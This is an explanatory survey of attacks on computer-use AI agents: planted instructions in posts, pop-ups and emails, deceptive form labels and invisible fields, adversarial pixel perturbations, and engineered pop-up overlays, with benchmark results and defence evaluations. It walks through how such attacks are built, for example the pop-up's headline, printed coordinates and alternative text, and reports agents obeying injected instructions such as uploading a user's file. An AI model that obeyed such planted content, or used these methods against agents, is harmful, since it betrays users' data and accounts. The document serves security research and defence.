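# Prompt Injection and Context Deception Against Computer-Use Agents: The Attack Families and Why They Differ

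## What a computer-use agent sees, and who can change it

A computer-use agent is an AI model that carries out a user's task by clicking, typing and scrolling in a graphical interface. The user asks for something, such as a cheap flight to Hawaii, and the agent works through websites or desktop programs until it finishes or gives up. Google and Anthropic offer developers tools for building such agents.

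Almost everything the agent learns while it works comes from the page it is viewing, and strangers write much of that page. Anyone who controls part of it can therefore mislead the agent. Researchers have built attacks using planted instructions, pop-up windows, nearly invisible form fields, advertisements and altered pixels. The best-known kind is indirect prompt injection, which places instructions in content the agent reads so that the agent follows them instead of the user's. Other attacks contain no instructions, only a false label or an ordinary-looking notice. Understanding why these attacks differ requires knowing what the agent receives at each step and who can alter it.

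### The loop

Google's *Computer Use* documentation describes a cycle of four steps. The developer's program sends the model the user's request and a screenshot. The model replies with an action, such as a click at a position given by two numbers between 0 and 1000. The program converts those numbers into a point on the real screen and performs the action in the browser, which the model can't control directly. The program then sends the model a new screenshot and the page's address, and the model chooses its next action.

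Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WAInjectBench*, a benchmark of methods for detecting attacks on web agents, write one turn of this loop as

$$a_t = f(o_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t])$$

Here $f$ is the model, and $a_t$ is the action it produces at step $t$. The observation $o_t$ is whatever the agent receives from the page at that step. $p_u$ is the user's prompt, and $p_s$ is the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. $H_t$ is the list of earlier actions, in brackets because some agents don't use it. Commercial systems fit this scheme. For example, Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* lists text, screenshots and a history of recent actions as inputs, and a proposed next action as the output.

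An attacker who alters the page changes one term:

$$a'_t = f(o'_t, p_u, p_s, [H_t])$$

The user's request, the system prompt and the model are all intact. The formula also doesn't record who wrote the text in $o_t$. A sentence from the shop and a sentence from an attacker both arrive there, so the model has to tell them apart by their content.

An attack at step $t$ can also affect later steps. The action $a'_t$ moves the website into a state the attacker wanted, so the next observation may be contaminated as well. Some attacks need only one click, while others need a sequence of actions. Liu and colleagues give the example of an agent that goes to the user's Reddit profile and replaces the email address with the attacker's, so that the attacker receives the account's verification codes. The agent's history can also carry contamination. In *SnapGuard*, a detector for agents that work from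 screenshots, Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) define the history as pairs of past screenshots and actions. An agent built that way still receives a doctored screenshot as input after it has left the page.

### The observation channels

A computer-use agent sees only part of a website's state. *VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024), a set of 910 tasks on copies of shopping, classifieds and forum sites, models this as a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the site is in some state $s_t$ and the agent gets a partial observation $o_t$. Designers choose what the observation includes from five main channels, and many agents combine several.

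The simplest input is the screenshot, a grid of coloured pixels. A screenshot-only agent gets nothing else from the page's content, so it has to find its target in the image and click by coordinates. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term "computer-use agent" for this kind, which can be confusing because the term also has a broader sense. *RiOSWorld* (2025), a test of risky behaviour on desktops, found in preliminary runs that its agents coped with screenshots alone, and dropped the other channels to save time and cost. *What Limits Virtual Agent Application?* (2025) reports that models trained on graphical interfaces can rely on screen captures, while general-purpose models gain a good deal from added structure.

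Set-of-Mark is a screenshot with a numbered box around every clickable element, usually accompanied by a text list of the marks. The agent names a number instead of guessing coordinates. In *VisualWebArena*, a script running in the page draws the boxes. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024) tried two other sources for the boxes: the operating system's tree of interface elements, and detectors that look only at pixels. The source matters for security because a method that reads the page or interface structure could box an element no person can see, while a pixel detector works only from the visible image.

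The accessibility tree is a simplified text structure of the page, made for screen readers and also fed to many agents. *WebArena* (2023) describes it as a subset of the page's full HTML tree, limited to the elements that matter for displaying the content. Each entry gives a role, a name and a reference number. In a sample from *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025), element 2 is a link named "SALES" and element 14 is a button named "Reload Data". The name may come from an aria-label, an HTML attribute that names an element for screen readers and is normally invisible on the page. According to OpenAI's *Publishers and Developers FAQ*, the browser ChatGPT Atlas used these labels and roles to interpret pages, and OpenAI advised site owners to write them well. OpenAI has since retired Atlas (*ChatGPT Atlas retirement*), but the method is common elsewhere. Playwright, a widely used browser-automation tool,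 has agents work from the tree instead of screenshots, according to the *Snapshots* page of its manual.

Raw HTML, the page's source, is the longest and most complete of the text channels and includes every attribute, link address and hidden element. Agents often get only an extract of it. The browser-use agents that Zhang and colleagues tested receive a screenshot and a list of the page's interactive elements, each with an index, a role and a label.

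Image captions differ from the other channels because neither the site nor the browser produces them. In *VisualWebArena*, a separate captioning model described every picture on the page, and the program inserted each description into the accessibility tree as the image's alternative text. In January 2024, these captions raised the share of tasks a text-only GPT-4 agent completed from 7.25% to 12.75%, compared with 88.7% for people. Captioning also means that someone who uploads a photograph can influence the text the agent reads through the image alone.

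No single combination has become standard. *OSWorld* (2024), an early desktop benchmark, compared the tree alone, the tree with a screenshot, and Set-of-Mark. *ProSoftArena* (2026) still tests screenshots, trees and Set-of-Mark on professional software. Among current products, Anthropic's *Browser use tool* gives the model both the tree and screenshots with coordinates, and Anthropic points developers to a separate computer use tool for whole desktops. Some designs fit more than one group. Du and colleagues class SeeAct, an academic agent, as screenshot-based, though it uses the page's HTML in a second round to choose which element to act on.

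### One page, several versions

A small shop page might contain four things: a "Continue" button, a text field the page's author has made almost fully transparent, a photograph of a kettle, and a price chart that a script draws onto a blank canvas. An agent's view of this page depends heavily on the channel through which it receives the page.

| Element | Screenshot | Accessibility tree | Raw HTML |
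|---|---|---|---|
| "Continue" button | Label and position | Role and name | Role, name and destination |
| Transparent text field | Practically nothing | Often a normal entry with a name | The field and its styling |
| Photograph of a kettle | The photograph | Alternative text, if any | File address and alternative text |
| Price chart | The chart | Little or nothing | A blank canvas and a script |

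The transparent field is in the HTML but effectively absent from the screenshot. The environmental injection attack (EIA) already uses this design, inserting HTML elements that collect what the agent meant to enter elsewhere. Liu and colleagues note that its low-opacity element does not appear in the text list that accompanies Set-of-Mark, although it can contaminate the accessibility tree and the raw HTML. A person watching the screen would see an ordinary page. The chart is the reverse case. Playwright's *Vision Mode* recommends screenshots for charts, maps and drawing surfaces because the accessibility tree does not cover them.

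The button matters most because its destination is stored in an HTML attribute, which a screenshot doesn't show. Whoever writes the page can print an address on the button, but it need not match the real one. Adding an accessibility tree may not help, since the links in the *Thinking vs. Doing* sample have names but no addresses, and the element lists in Zhang and colleagues' experiments also omit addresses. An agent on Google's loop learns the new address only when the program returns it after the click, which is too late if the click started a download.

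A button's visible text can read "Continue" while its aria-label reads something else, so an agent that sees only screenshots and an agent that works from the accessibility tree get different labels for the same button.

### Who can write to the page

The site owner can add pop-ups, insert elements into the HTML, alter the pixels the browser displays, or change anything else on the site. Liu and colleagues also treat an intruder who has taken over an honest site as an owner, because the intruder has the same powers. Unlike other attackers, an attacker in this position controls both the page's structure and its appearance, and so can deliberately make the channels disagree.

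A user who posts content has far less control over the page. They can supply a product listing with pictures and a description on a shopping site, or a post or comment on a forum. The site's own code decides where the text goes and how it looks, and the poster normally cannot add an overlay or a form field. But the site still copies the text into every channel, because it is built to display user content. The WASP benchmark, for example, plants instructions in Reddit posts and GitLab issues. Liu and colleagues list it as contaminating the screenshot, the Set-of-Mark text, the accessibility tree and the raw HTML.

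The advertiser falls between the two, paying for a region of somebody else's page. *ANGLER* (2026), a benchmark with an adaptive attacker, treats promoted cards and corner advertisements as a separate surface, alongside ordinary page content, notices and pop-ups. The attacker in Zhang and colleagues' study can display a pop-up through an advertising slot and also controls the page that its button opens. An advertiser confined to a small rectangle on the host page may therefore control everything the agent sees after one click.

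Published classifications do not handle these positions consistently. Liu and colleagues include only owners and malicious users, while Du and colleagues group third-party images with user-generated ones under "malicious content provider". The benchmark VPI-Bench delivers instructions through pop-ups, emails and messages. Liu and colleagues classify its attacker as a malicious user in their table but as a website owner in their text. This inconsistency is understandable because the benchmark spans more than one position. Anybody can send an email, but a pop-up requires some control over the page.

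Some experiments do not test whether an attacker could change what the agent sees. *EVA* (2025), a study of pop-ups, writes the contaminated observation as $S' = \text{Overlay}(S, p)$, where the experimenter composites a pop-up $p$ onto the screenshot $S$. This is a fair way to test how a model reacts to a pop-up, but a real attacker has no access to the screenshot and must get the pop-up into the page. When Liu and colleagues reused an earlier pop-up attack that had edited screenshots directly, they rebuilt it by editing the website's source.

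An attacker's position also doesn't determine how much they know about the agent. An owner may know nothing about the visiting agent (researchers call this black-box access) or may have its model's parameters (white-box access). Attacks that compute pixel changes against the agent's own model require white-box access.

### What a success rate counts

Studies report their results as an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the agent does what the attacker wanted. Each study defines the attacker's goal differently, so it would mean very little to rank the rates that Liu and colleagues quote, which are up to 67% for perturbed product images, 86% for pop-ups and up to 100% for VPI-Bench.

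Zhang and colleagues report that the pop-up study counted clicks on the pop-up and did not follow what came afterwards, while VPI-Bench used language models to judge whether the agent had completed the malicious task. Their own study, which tracks a hijacking through three stages, counts a login attack as complete once the agent types any text into the fake sign-in page, which is closer to an attempt than a completed task. Trials also vary in length. *EVA* examines a single decision on a single screen, whereas Zhang and colleagues let their agents run for up to 8 or 12 steps, which gives the agents more chances to go wrong or to recover.

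Reported success rates also depend on the number of tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give examples from jailbreaking, the practice of wording a request so that a chat model complies with something it should refuse. One earlier paper had reported success rates of 0.89 for its own method and 0.31 for a rival. The new method had 392 sampled responses per request and needed only one to succeed, while the rival had a single response. If each try has a 1% chance of success, 392 tries yield at least one success with probability $1 - 0.99^{392}$, about 0.98. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 requests to Llama 2, a model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With 50 samples per request, the success rate was 0.83, compared with the 0.31 an earlier study had reported for single tries.

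The same arithmetic applies to agents. A planted comment that works on one visit in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten independent visits. A user who sends an agent to that page once faces a 10% risk, while an attacker who can wait for ten visits has the 65% chance.

Whoever or whatever scores the trials also makes mistakes. If the true success probability is $\alpha$, the expected reported rate is

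$$\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues give a case with two systems that are equally vulnerable, $\alpha = 0.5$ for both, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. The reported rates still come out at 0.60 and 0.46. A judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first system, and 0.76 and 0.16 on the second, would produce exactly that gap.

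Comparisons within one study are more reliable, provided that the pages, the agent, the number of tries and the criterion stay fixed while the defence changes. Even then, the comparison can be misleading if a defence changes how the agent writes or behaves and the judge makes more errors on one style than on the other. Zhang and colleagues used server logs and page addresses instead of a language-model judge, which removes much of that problem for events such as a file request, but doesn't show whether a click alone should have counted.

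## Planted instructions, deceptive context and altered pixels

An attacker who controls part of a page can write an instruction and hope the agent obeys it. They can also write something false but ordinary, such as a wrong label on a form field, and leave the agent to act on it. Or they can change the page's pixels by amounts a person would hardly notice, calculated to make a particular model produce the output they want. Researchers have built all three kinds of attack, but they define the boundaries between them differently and often use the same name for two of them.

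### Where to draw the line

*In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) divides attacks by what a person can perceive. It defines adversarial attacks as those that use pixel changes too small to notice, or strings of characters that manipulate the model. It defines context deception as the use of content that a person can perceive and understand, such as a fake pop-up window or a misleading form. Planted instructions and false labels both count as context deception, because the content doesn't have to include an instruction.

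Yang and colleagues wrote in March 2025 that adversarial attacks transfer poorly (an attack built against one model tends to fail against another) and that mature defences against them already exist. They argued that context deception transfers well because both people and any capable model can read it. They therefore focused on defending against context deception.

The word "perceive" does not fit one of their own examples. They count EIA as context deception, yet they describe its HTML elements as invisible forms, which a person looking at the screen would not perceive. That person could open the page's source and understand the label, but nobody could understand the altered pixels in a perturbed photograph. Readability therefore fits the examples better than visibility. It also explains the prediction about transfer, since a label in plain English means much the same thing to every model.

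Later papers used the names even less consistently. *VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses "visual prompt injection" for pop-ups, emails and messages that openly tell the agent what to do. *MIRAGE* (Dai, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses the same phrase for an advertisement whose pixels steer the model, though it still looks like an advertisement. The term therefore covers both attacks that anyone could spot and ones that very few people would notice.

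Liu and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether each malicious text they collected contained an explicit instruction, one that openly tells the agent what to do. They counted a text only if both human annotators said yes. All 84 texts from WASP, all 216 from the pop-up attack and all 145 from VPI-Bench qualified, but only 62 of the 248 EIA texts did, and 94 of the 298 captions produced by an attack through product photographs. The other 390 of the 991 texts had no agreed instruction, though some may be borderline because a split vote counted as a no.

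This criterion helps identify attacks that a filter for commands would miss, such as a false label, which contains no command. Liu and colleagues report that detectors largely fail on attacks that give no explicit instruction. But the criterion applies only to text, so it can't classify an attack like MIRAGE, where the attacker writes nothing.

### Planted instructions

*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) tests the simplest form of planted instruction. While doing a task for its user, the agent reads a forum post or code issue containing instructions to take a series of actions. The paper argues that earlier tests focused on single, isolated goals, used instructions that were too easy or not really malicious, and often gave the attacker unreasonable access.

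Attack success rates depend heavily on what counts as success. In WASP, Evtimov and colleagues found that simple instructions written by people partly deceived strong agents at very high rates, but that the agents often failed to finish what the attacker wanted, a pattern called "security by incompetence". Later papers quote WASP's rates without separating the two outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite a success rate of up to 97.6%, while *When Bots Take the Bait* (2026) cites a range of 16% to 86%. Since the agents often failed to finish, the highest figures probably count agents that only started to obey.

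A gap of this kind can arise even when the agent isn't cautious. Suppose an attack takes five steps and the agent gets each one right 80% of the time. An agent that always starts on the attack will finish it with probability $0.8^5$, or about 33%. It makes the same kinds of mistakes on the attacker's task as on the user's, so a better model will complete the attack more often.

VPI-Bench measures both outcomes. Its 306 cases run on imitations of five platforms: 79 each on Amazon, Booking and BBC News, 46 in email and 23 on Messenger. The planted instruction appears in a pop-up on the first three and as an ordinary email or chat message on the other two. In just over half of the cases, the attacker tries to make the agent both leak private information and perform an unauthorised action, such as sending a message or changing a file. Cao and colleagues had three language models judge from each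 record whether the agent had attempted the attack and whether it had completed it, then took the majority verdict. These verdicts matched human labels 98% of the time on attempts and 95% on completions.

The table gives their results for four of the eight agents, showing first the percentage of cases attempted and then the percentage completed. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its row shows how an older model performed.

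| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, whole computer | 47.8 / 31.7 | 59.4 / 36.7 | 19.4 / 16.7 | 59.0 / 46.2 | 38.5 / 37.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser only | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98.3 | 100 / 96.5 | 23.3 / 16.7 | 41.7 / 36.7 |
| GPT-5, browser only | 100 / 96.5 | 100 / 84.2 | 100 / 96.5 | 80.0 / 76.7 | 56.7 / 50.0 |
| GPT-4o, browser only | 100 / 87.7 | 100 / 84.2 | 94.7 / 49.1 | 66.7 / 60.0 | 45.0 / 40.0 |

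An agent can look secure because it lacks the skill to complete an attack. In the BBC column, GPT-4o attempted nearly every attack and completed about half, while GPT-5 attempted all of them and completed 96.5%. Completion rates alone would make GPT-4o look much safer, although it attempted almost as many attacks. Booking shows no such change. Cao and colleagues also tested UI-TARS, a model trained specifically to operate graphical interfaces, and left it out of the main results because it fell for the attacks but lacked the skill to carry them out.

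An attack that stops halfway can still do harm. Cao and colleagues recorded cases of partial execution, such as one where an agent was told to upload a user's file and then delete it. The agent only uploaded the file, but that was enough to send it off the user's machine.

The two Sonnet 3.7 rows are harder to interpret. Cao and colleagues credit the lower rates in the first row to Anthropic's training against prompt injection and to an extra layer of protection in its computer-use framework, which the open-source browser framework lacks. These may partly explain the gap, but the two set-ups faced different cases, since 71.6% of the benchmark requires access to the computer's files or commands and the rest needs only a browser. They also received the page differently, as screenshots in Anthropic's framework and with page elements in the other. A protective layer alone doesn't explain why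 the ranking flips on Messenger, where the protected set-up attempted 59.0% of the attacks and the unprotected one 23.3%.

Agents appear much more likely to attempt a planted instruction when it fits the user's task. Cao and colleagues compared two harmless requests using Gemini 2.5 Pro on the email platform. The agent attempted 96.67% of the attacks when asked to reply to emails, but only 16.67% when asked for a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send one more looks like part of the job. The difference is very large, though it comes from one model on one platform. Cao and colleagues give a similar explanation for the low BBC rates of the whole-computer agents, which were asked to summarise the day's news while a pop-up asked for something unrelated.

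So an explicit instruction also depends on its context. An attacker who can't see the user's request has to guess what will look natural, and a message in an inbox is a fairly safe guess. The two Claude models that Cao and colleagues studied in detail, Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 3.5 (2024), recognised fewer than 16% of the email attacks as attacks. Sonnet 3.5 recognised 64.4% of the attacks on Booking.

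### Altered pixels

A perturbation attack contains no message that a person could read. The attacker starts with an image $x$ and looks for a small change $\delta$ that makes the model likely to produce an output $z$ of the attacker's choosing:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \log \pi(z \mid x + \delta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns to the output, and $\epsilon$ limits how much any colour value may change. Researchers often set this limit at about 16 steps on a scale of 256, which they treat as hard to notice. To find a good $\delta$ efficiently, the attacker needs to know how the model's output responds to each pixel, which normally requires the model's parameters. The three attacks below differ mainly in which model's parameters they need and how much of the page they may alter.

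Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents*, tested the attacks that require the least control over what the agent sees. Their benchmark, VWA-Adv, has 200 attack tasks on the VisualWebArena sites. The attacker is a seller or poster who can alter one of their own photographs, which makes up less than 5% of the pixels the agent sees. Some attacks try to make the agent believe something false about an item, such as its colour or price. Others try to make it take an action, such as adding the item to the basket. They chose tasks that an agent could complete without interference and started each trial on the page with the altered photograph, so their success rates apply to agents that were certain to encounter the attack.

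Many agents of that period used a captioning model to describe pictures. This model was often small and open, so an attacker could calculate the pixel changes $\delta$ against it even when the main model was secret. In these trials, 92% of the captions contained the attacker's text. The GPT-4o agent then pursued the attacker's goal 31% of the time, and an agent using the older GPT-4V did so up to 67% of the time.

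In this attack, the main model receives an ordinary sentence as the photograph's caption. The photograph looks unchanged to a person, but the caption gives a false description or an order. Liu and colleagues found an explicit instruction in 94 of 298 such captions. The attack therefore begins as altered pixels and ends as deceptive context or a planted instruction, depending on the caption.

WebInject requires far more control. *EnvInjection* (Wang, Bloch and colleagues, 2025), an early version of the paper that became *WebInject*, assumes an attacker who has a site owner's powers and the parameters of the agent's model. The perturbation can cover the whole visible page. Each monitor type has a colour profile that shifts the pixel values between the page and the screenshot, and a finely calculated perturbation does not survive the shift. Older attacks that ignored the colour profile scored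 zero in the paper's tests. Wang and colleagues trained a separate neural network to imitate the conversion, so that they could account for it when calculating the perturbation.

Against five open models, the attack succeeded in 96.3% to 97.5% of trials. Success meant that the model output exactly the chosen action, by default a click on a randomly selected point. Pop-ups with written instructions, which had to draw a click to the same point, succeeded in 2.5% to 34.5% of trials. Wang and colleagues built each perturbation for one page, one user request and one action, though rewording the request lowered the success rate only slightly, from 98.8% to 95.7% in one comparison. They measured a single decision, so the result doesn't show whether a longer attack would work. They also acknowledge that an attacker can't normally rewrite the source of a site like Amazon.

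MIRAGE, from June 2026, removes that last assumption. Dai and colleagues limit the attacker to one region of about 300 by 300 pixels on an otherwise legitimate page, roughly what an advertiser or merchant controls. They use an image-generating model to redraw the picture in that region so that it still looks natural but pushes the agent towards an action the attacker has chosen. They also make faint changes to the picture's darker parts.

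Their explanation of why so small a region can redirect the agent rests on attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs parts of its input. The model cuts the screenshot into patches and forms a weighted sum of their contents:

$$R = \sum_{i \in \text{page}} w_i v_i + \sum_{j \in \text{ad}} w_j v_j$$

The weights $w$ add up to one, so if the advertisement's patches receive most of the weight, the rest of the page counts for less, however large it is. Dai and colleagues show a map of one model's attention moving towards the advertisement, but they offer it only as an illustration, because attention in these models is too complex for one map to be conclusive.

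The MIRAGE study used 163 tasks from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded tasks on real websites. Against the academic agent SeeAct running on four open models, the attack controlled the final choice of action and page element in 70.2% to 97.2% of cases. To test stealth, the study had 30 people compare pairs of screenshots and pick the one that looked malicious. They picked MIRAGE's in 22 of 300 comparisons, but most of the competing screenshots had text written across them. Because people only compared screenshots, the study doesn't measure how often someone would notice anything wrong with a MIRAGE page shown by itself.

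### Do pixel attacks transfer, and can anyone stop them?

The evidence differs for the two parts of Yang and colleagues' claim. Most later evidence supports the part about transfer. The table compares each attack's success when the attacker had the relevant parameters with its success when the attacker did not.

| Attack | Parameters the attacker needs | With them | Without them |
|---|---|---|---|
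| VWA-Adv (models from 2023–24) | The captioner's | 31% (GPT-4o), up to 67% (GPT-4V) | 10% to 19% (GPT-4o) |
| WebInject | The agent's model | 96% to 98% | 4.1% on average, in Dai and colleagues' reproduction |
| MIRAGE | The agent's model | 70% to 97% | 10.5% on average |

For the VWA-Adv figures in the last column, Wu and colleagues calculated the perturbation against several versions of CLIP, an openly available model that scores how well pictures and text match. When GPT-4o wrote its own captions, 38% of them came out as the attacker intended, and the attack succeeded 19% of the time. Without captions it succeeded 10% of the time, because the altered photograph was only part of the screenshot. A synthetic test confirmed the effect of size, with the attack succeeding 29% of the time at the smallest relative size and 55% at the largest. Text on the page that described the real photograph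 lowered these figures to 13% and 38%.

Wang and colleagues did not test WebInject on closed models because they lacked the computing power. The 4.1% comes from Dai and colleagues, who rebuilt the attack without access to the original code. Their version was weaker than the original in the setting where WebInject was first tested, so the figure may be somewhat low.

MIRAGE reports transfer success rates of 8.4% on GPT-5.4 and 13.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, both commercial models. Dai and colleagues also tested a plain instruction written in the same small region, which required no calculation. It worked on GPT-5.4 in 13.5% of cases, or about 22 of 163 tasks, compared with about 14 for MIRAGE's image. Against a model the attacker can't inspect, the image had no clear advantage except that people were less likely to notice it.

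The same experiment weakens the other half of Yang and colleagues' prediction, that readable attacks transfer well. The plain instruction succeeded 8.9% of the time on average across six models, and it did poorly on nearly all of them. VPI-Bench's instructions reached a 100% success rate on some platforms, so readable text can work across models, but models don't follow an instruction just because they can read it.

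Poor transfer also doesn't protect agents that run on open models, because an attacker can download the parameters and calculate against them. Dai and colleagues chose open models because users run agents on them to save money. If a company keeps its main model secret but adds an open captioner, as in VWA-Adv, an attacker can calculate against the captioner instead.

In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*, Han, Li and colleagues (2026) present the newest attack, WebMirage (unrelated to MIRAGE), which also confines the attacker to a single image. They criticize earlier attacks for relying on the numbers by which many agents pick page elements, since these change when the page reloads or items move. An attack that makes the model answer "21" fails if the attacker's product is now number 17. When Han and colleagues retested VWA-Adv and a similar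 attack, counting only what the browser actually did, neither averaged above 17.4% success.

WebMirage prepares its image for many page arrangements, with different neighbouring items and numbering. It averaged a 91.9% success rate over 2,250 tasks, and Han and colleagues report that it also works on models not used to build it. The attacker still needs full access to an open model and the agent's code while preparing the image. The task is also much less harmful than deleting files, since the agent picks the attacker's listing over others that would have served the user about as well. Still, older attacks had low success rates partly because the attacks were weak, so those rates are poor evidence that the agents were robust.

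The claim about mature defences has less support. Yang and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Jain and others on baseline defences, but Wu and colleagues had already tried one of them, paraphrasing untrusted text before the model reads it. Paraphrasing lowered the captioner attack's success rate only from 31% to 27.5%, and warnings in the system prompt didn't help. Wu and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o did better than GPT-4V because OpenAI had trained it to rank the user's instructions above those it finds in content, but a 31% success rate means the problem isn't solved.

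One defence did reduce attack success to nearly zero in their tests. The agent sent each picture to the main model separately, asked for a new caption, and overrode any text that disagreed with it. But 70% of the pages had more than ten pictures, so the method needs many extra calls to the model. An attacker who knows about the check can also target the model that performs it. Wu and colleagues put an upper limit of 38% on such an attacker's success, because the CLIP method corrupted 38% of captions.

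A second component that reviewed the agent's work had a similar weakness. Attack success fell from 31% without a reviewer to 25% with one that saw only clean captions. When the reviewer also saw the attacker's caption, attack success was 36%. The corrupted reviewer approved bad actions and sometimes sent the agent back to perform them.

Wu and colleagues didn't try adversarial training, in which developers train the model on attacked examples. It may do better than the defences they did try, and Yang and colleagues list it among the mature ones. But Han and colleagues found that three existing defences for agents had limited effect on WebMirage, and that defences designed for it reduced its success only when they also made the agent substantially worse at ordinary tasks. On this evidence, Yang and colleagues were wrong that the defences were already in place, though they were roughly right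 that pixel attacks transfer poorly to closed models.

### Four hard cases

Some overlays tell the agent to click them. Yang and colleagues, who used such pop-ups in their experiments, class them as context deception because a person can read them. Liu and colleagues' annotators would mark the same overlays as explicit instructions. Both labels are correct because context deception is the wider term. Whatever a paper calls the attack, the overlay contains an instruction that a defence against planted instructions could detect.

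A sign-in notice is harder to classify. A fake sign-in page asks for the same things as a real one. Its button may carry an imperative verb, but so do buttons on honest sites, and two annotators could easily disagree about whether that amounts to an instruction. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, it doesn't count as one if they disagree. This seems right, because the deception lies in who is asking for the password and where it goes. Deleting every command from the page would leave the deception intact, and doing the same to honest sign-in pages would break them.

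A form field with a false label contains no instruction either. It is deceptive context, even if the label sits in the aria-label of a nearly transparent field, where people rarely look. A strict test of visibility would wrongly group such a label with the pixel attacks, but nobody optimized it against a particular model, and anyone who opens the source can understand it. A screenshot-only agent never receives the aria-label, which is why Liu and colleagues made no screenshots for the EIA texts that lacked an explicit instruction.

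The definitions conflict most over text too faint for a person to read. Pale grey words on a white background are a matter of pixels, and a person can't perceive them, so Yang and colleagues' wording points to an adversarial attack. But this is a planted instruction, because the attacker needs no access to a model and no calculation. The attack should work on any model that can pick out the words, and it should fail if the image is shrunk until they blur. Turning up the contrast on the screenshot would distinguish the two in most cases, because it makes a planted instruction legible but only makes the noise of a perturbation more visible.

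## Pop-up overlays

A pop-up attack places a clickable overlay on the screen to get the agent to click it. The attacker might buy an advertising slot, inject a script into a poorly protected website or send a clickable image by email. Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024), in *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, built the version that several later studies test or modify. They deliberately made their pop-ups look suspicious. People often give a task to an agent so that they don't have to watch the screen, and in that case it hardly matters whether a person would spot the trick.

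### The four parts

The attention hook is a short headline that makes the pop-up look relevant. By default, a language model condenses the user's request into a few words, so an agent asked to change a profile name sees a window that appears to be about changing that name. Below the headline, an instruction tells the agent where to click, either as screen coordinates or as the number of the pop-up's Set-of-Mark box. The agent can copy those numbers into its next action without finding the target itself. A banner reading "OK" makes the image look like a button. The last part is alternative text, which is invisible on the screen but reaches some agents through the accessibility tree. It repeats the headline and the instruction so that the tree matches the screenshot.

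These pop-ups are planted instructions as well as overlays. Unlike the forum posts in WASP, they need only a single click to succeed by this study's definition, so even a less capable agent can complete the attack.

The default version assumes the attacker knows the user's request, the pop-up's exact position and how the agent numbers elements. Zhang, Yu and Yang tested this case first, then removed these advantages one at a time.

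### What the 86% measures

"Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups" tested five models from 2024 (GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet) on 50 easy tasks from OSWorld and 72 from VisualWebArena. On average, the agents clicked a pop-up in 86% of the steps where one appeared. The rate was about 93% for screenshot-only agents on OSWorld, 92% for Set-of-Mark agents on the same tasks and 73% for Set-of-Mark agents on VisualWebArena. No model stood out as robust.

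The agents also completed 47% fewer tasks, with average success across the three settings falling from about 35% to 18%. Most of the loss occurred on OSWorld, where screenshot-only agents went from 15% to 3% and Set-of-Mark agents from 36% to 6%. On VisualWebArena, success fell only from 53% to 46%.

The two benchmarks differ so much because each click on the pop-up used up one step, and their step limits differed. The test program discarded the click and drew the pop-up again at the next step. OSWorld tasks allowed 15 steps, so an agent that used 93% of them on the pop-up had about one left for the task. VisualWebArena tasks allowed 30, so an agent that used 73% of them had about eight left, and more than half of those tasks take five steps or fewer. The drop in task success therefore measures lost steps. A real pop-up would open another page or start a download, and Zhang, Yu and Yang say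 their task figures vastly understate that kind of damage.

The risk also adds up over the steps of a task. In one test with a warning in the prompt, the agent clicked a pop-up in 10.4% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks, and one click may be enough for the attack to succeed.

### What makes the agent click

The table gives the percentage of steps in which the agent clicked the pop-up, for the full attack and for versions that each change one element. Both OSWorld agents used GPT-4 Turbo, and the VisualWebArena agent used GPT-4o.

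| Version of the pop-up | Screenshot-only, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark, OSWorld | Set-of-Mark, VisualWebArena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 93.3 | 91.8 | 62.1 |
| Headline guesses the user's request | 53.9 | 34.4 | 8.0 |
| Headline is a fake virus alert | 90.0 | 58.3 | 1.1 |
| Instruction gives no position | 11.3 | 72.8 | 58.4 |
| Banner says it is an advertisement | 66.5 | 77.9 | above 55 |
| No alternative text | not applicable | 68.1 | 42.9 |
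| Half the size | 87.4 | 90.1 | 60.0 |
| No text at all | 2.4 | 3.7 | 0.0 |

When a language model had to guess the user's request from what was on the screen, the attack's average success rate fell by 61% in relative terms. This result matters most in practice because an outside attacker normally has to guess the request too. Even so, pop-ups based on the guess got the screenshot-only agent to click more than half the time, and the guessing model had no browsing history or user profile to work from. Later variants link the pop-up to the user's task in other ways. *Prismata* (2026), for example, uses WebArena sites to test pop-ups that claim the task is already complete or offer a one-click shortcut.

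The fake virus alert requires no knowledge of the user, and its results vary widely. The screenshot-only agent tended to deal with the supposed virus before getting on with its task. Zhang, Yu and Yang suspect that safety training on text protected the Set-of-Mark agents, which also received the alert as alternative text. Their explanation is plausible on OSWorld, where both agents used the same model. The 1.1% result comes from a different model on different sites, so it may have other causes.

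The paper concludes that an attacker hardly needs to know the pop-up's position or how the agent works, but its results support this only for Set-of-Mark agents. Giving those agents coordinates instead of a box number lowered the attack success rate by only 4.3 and 12.8 points, and a plain "click here" also worked. Against the screenshot-only agent, "click here" cut the success rate from 93.3% to 11.3%. General-purpose models in 2024 were bad at locating things in an image, so without printed coordinates the agent usually missed the pop-up. This inaccuracy offers little protection, and it disappears as agents improve. Screenshot-based agents tested in 2026 click on pop-ups with no printed coordinates.

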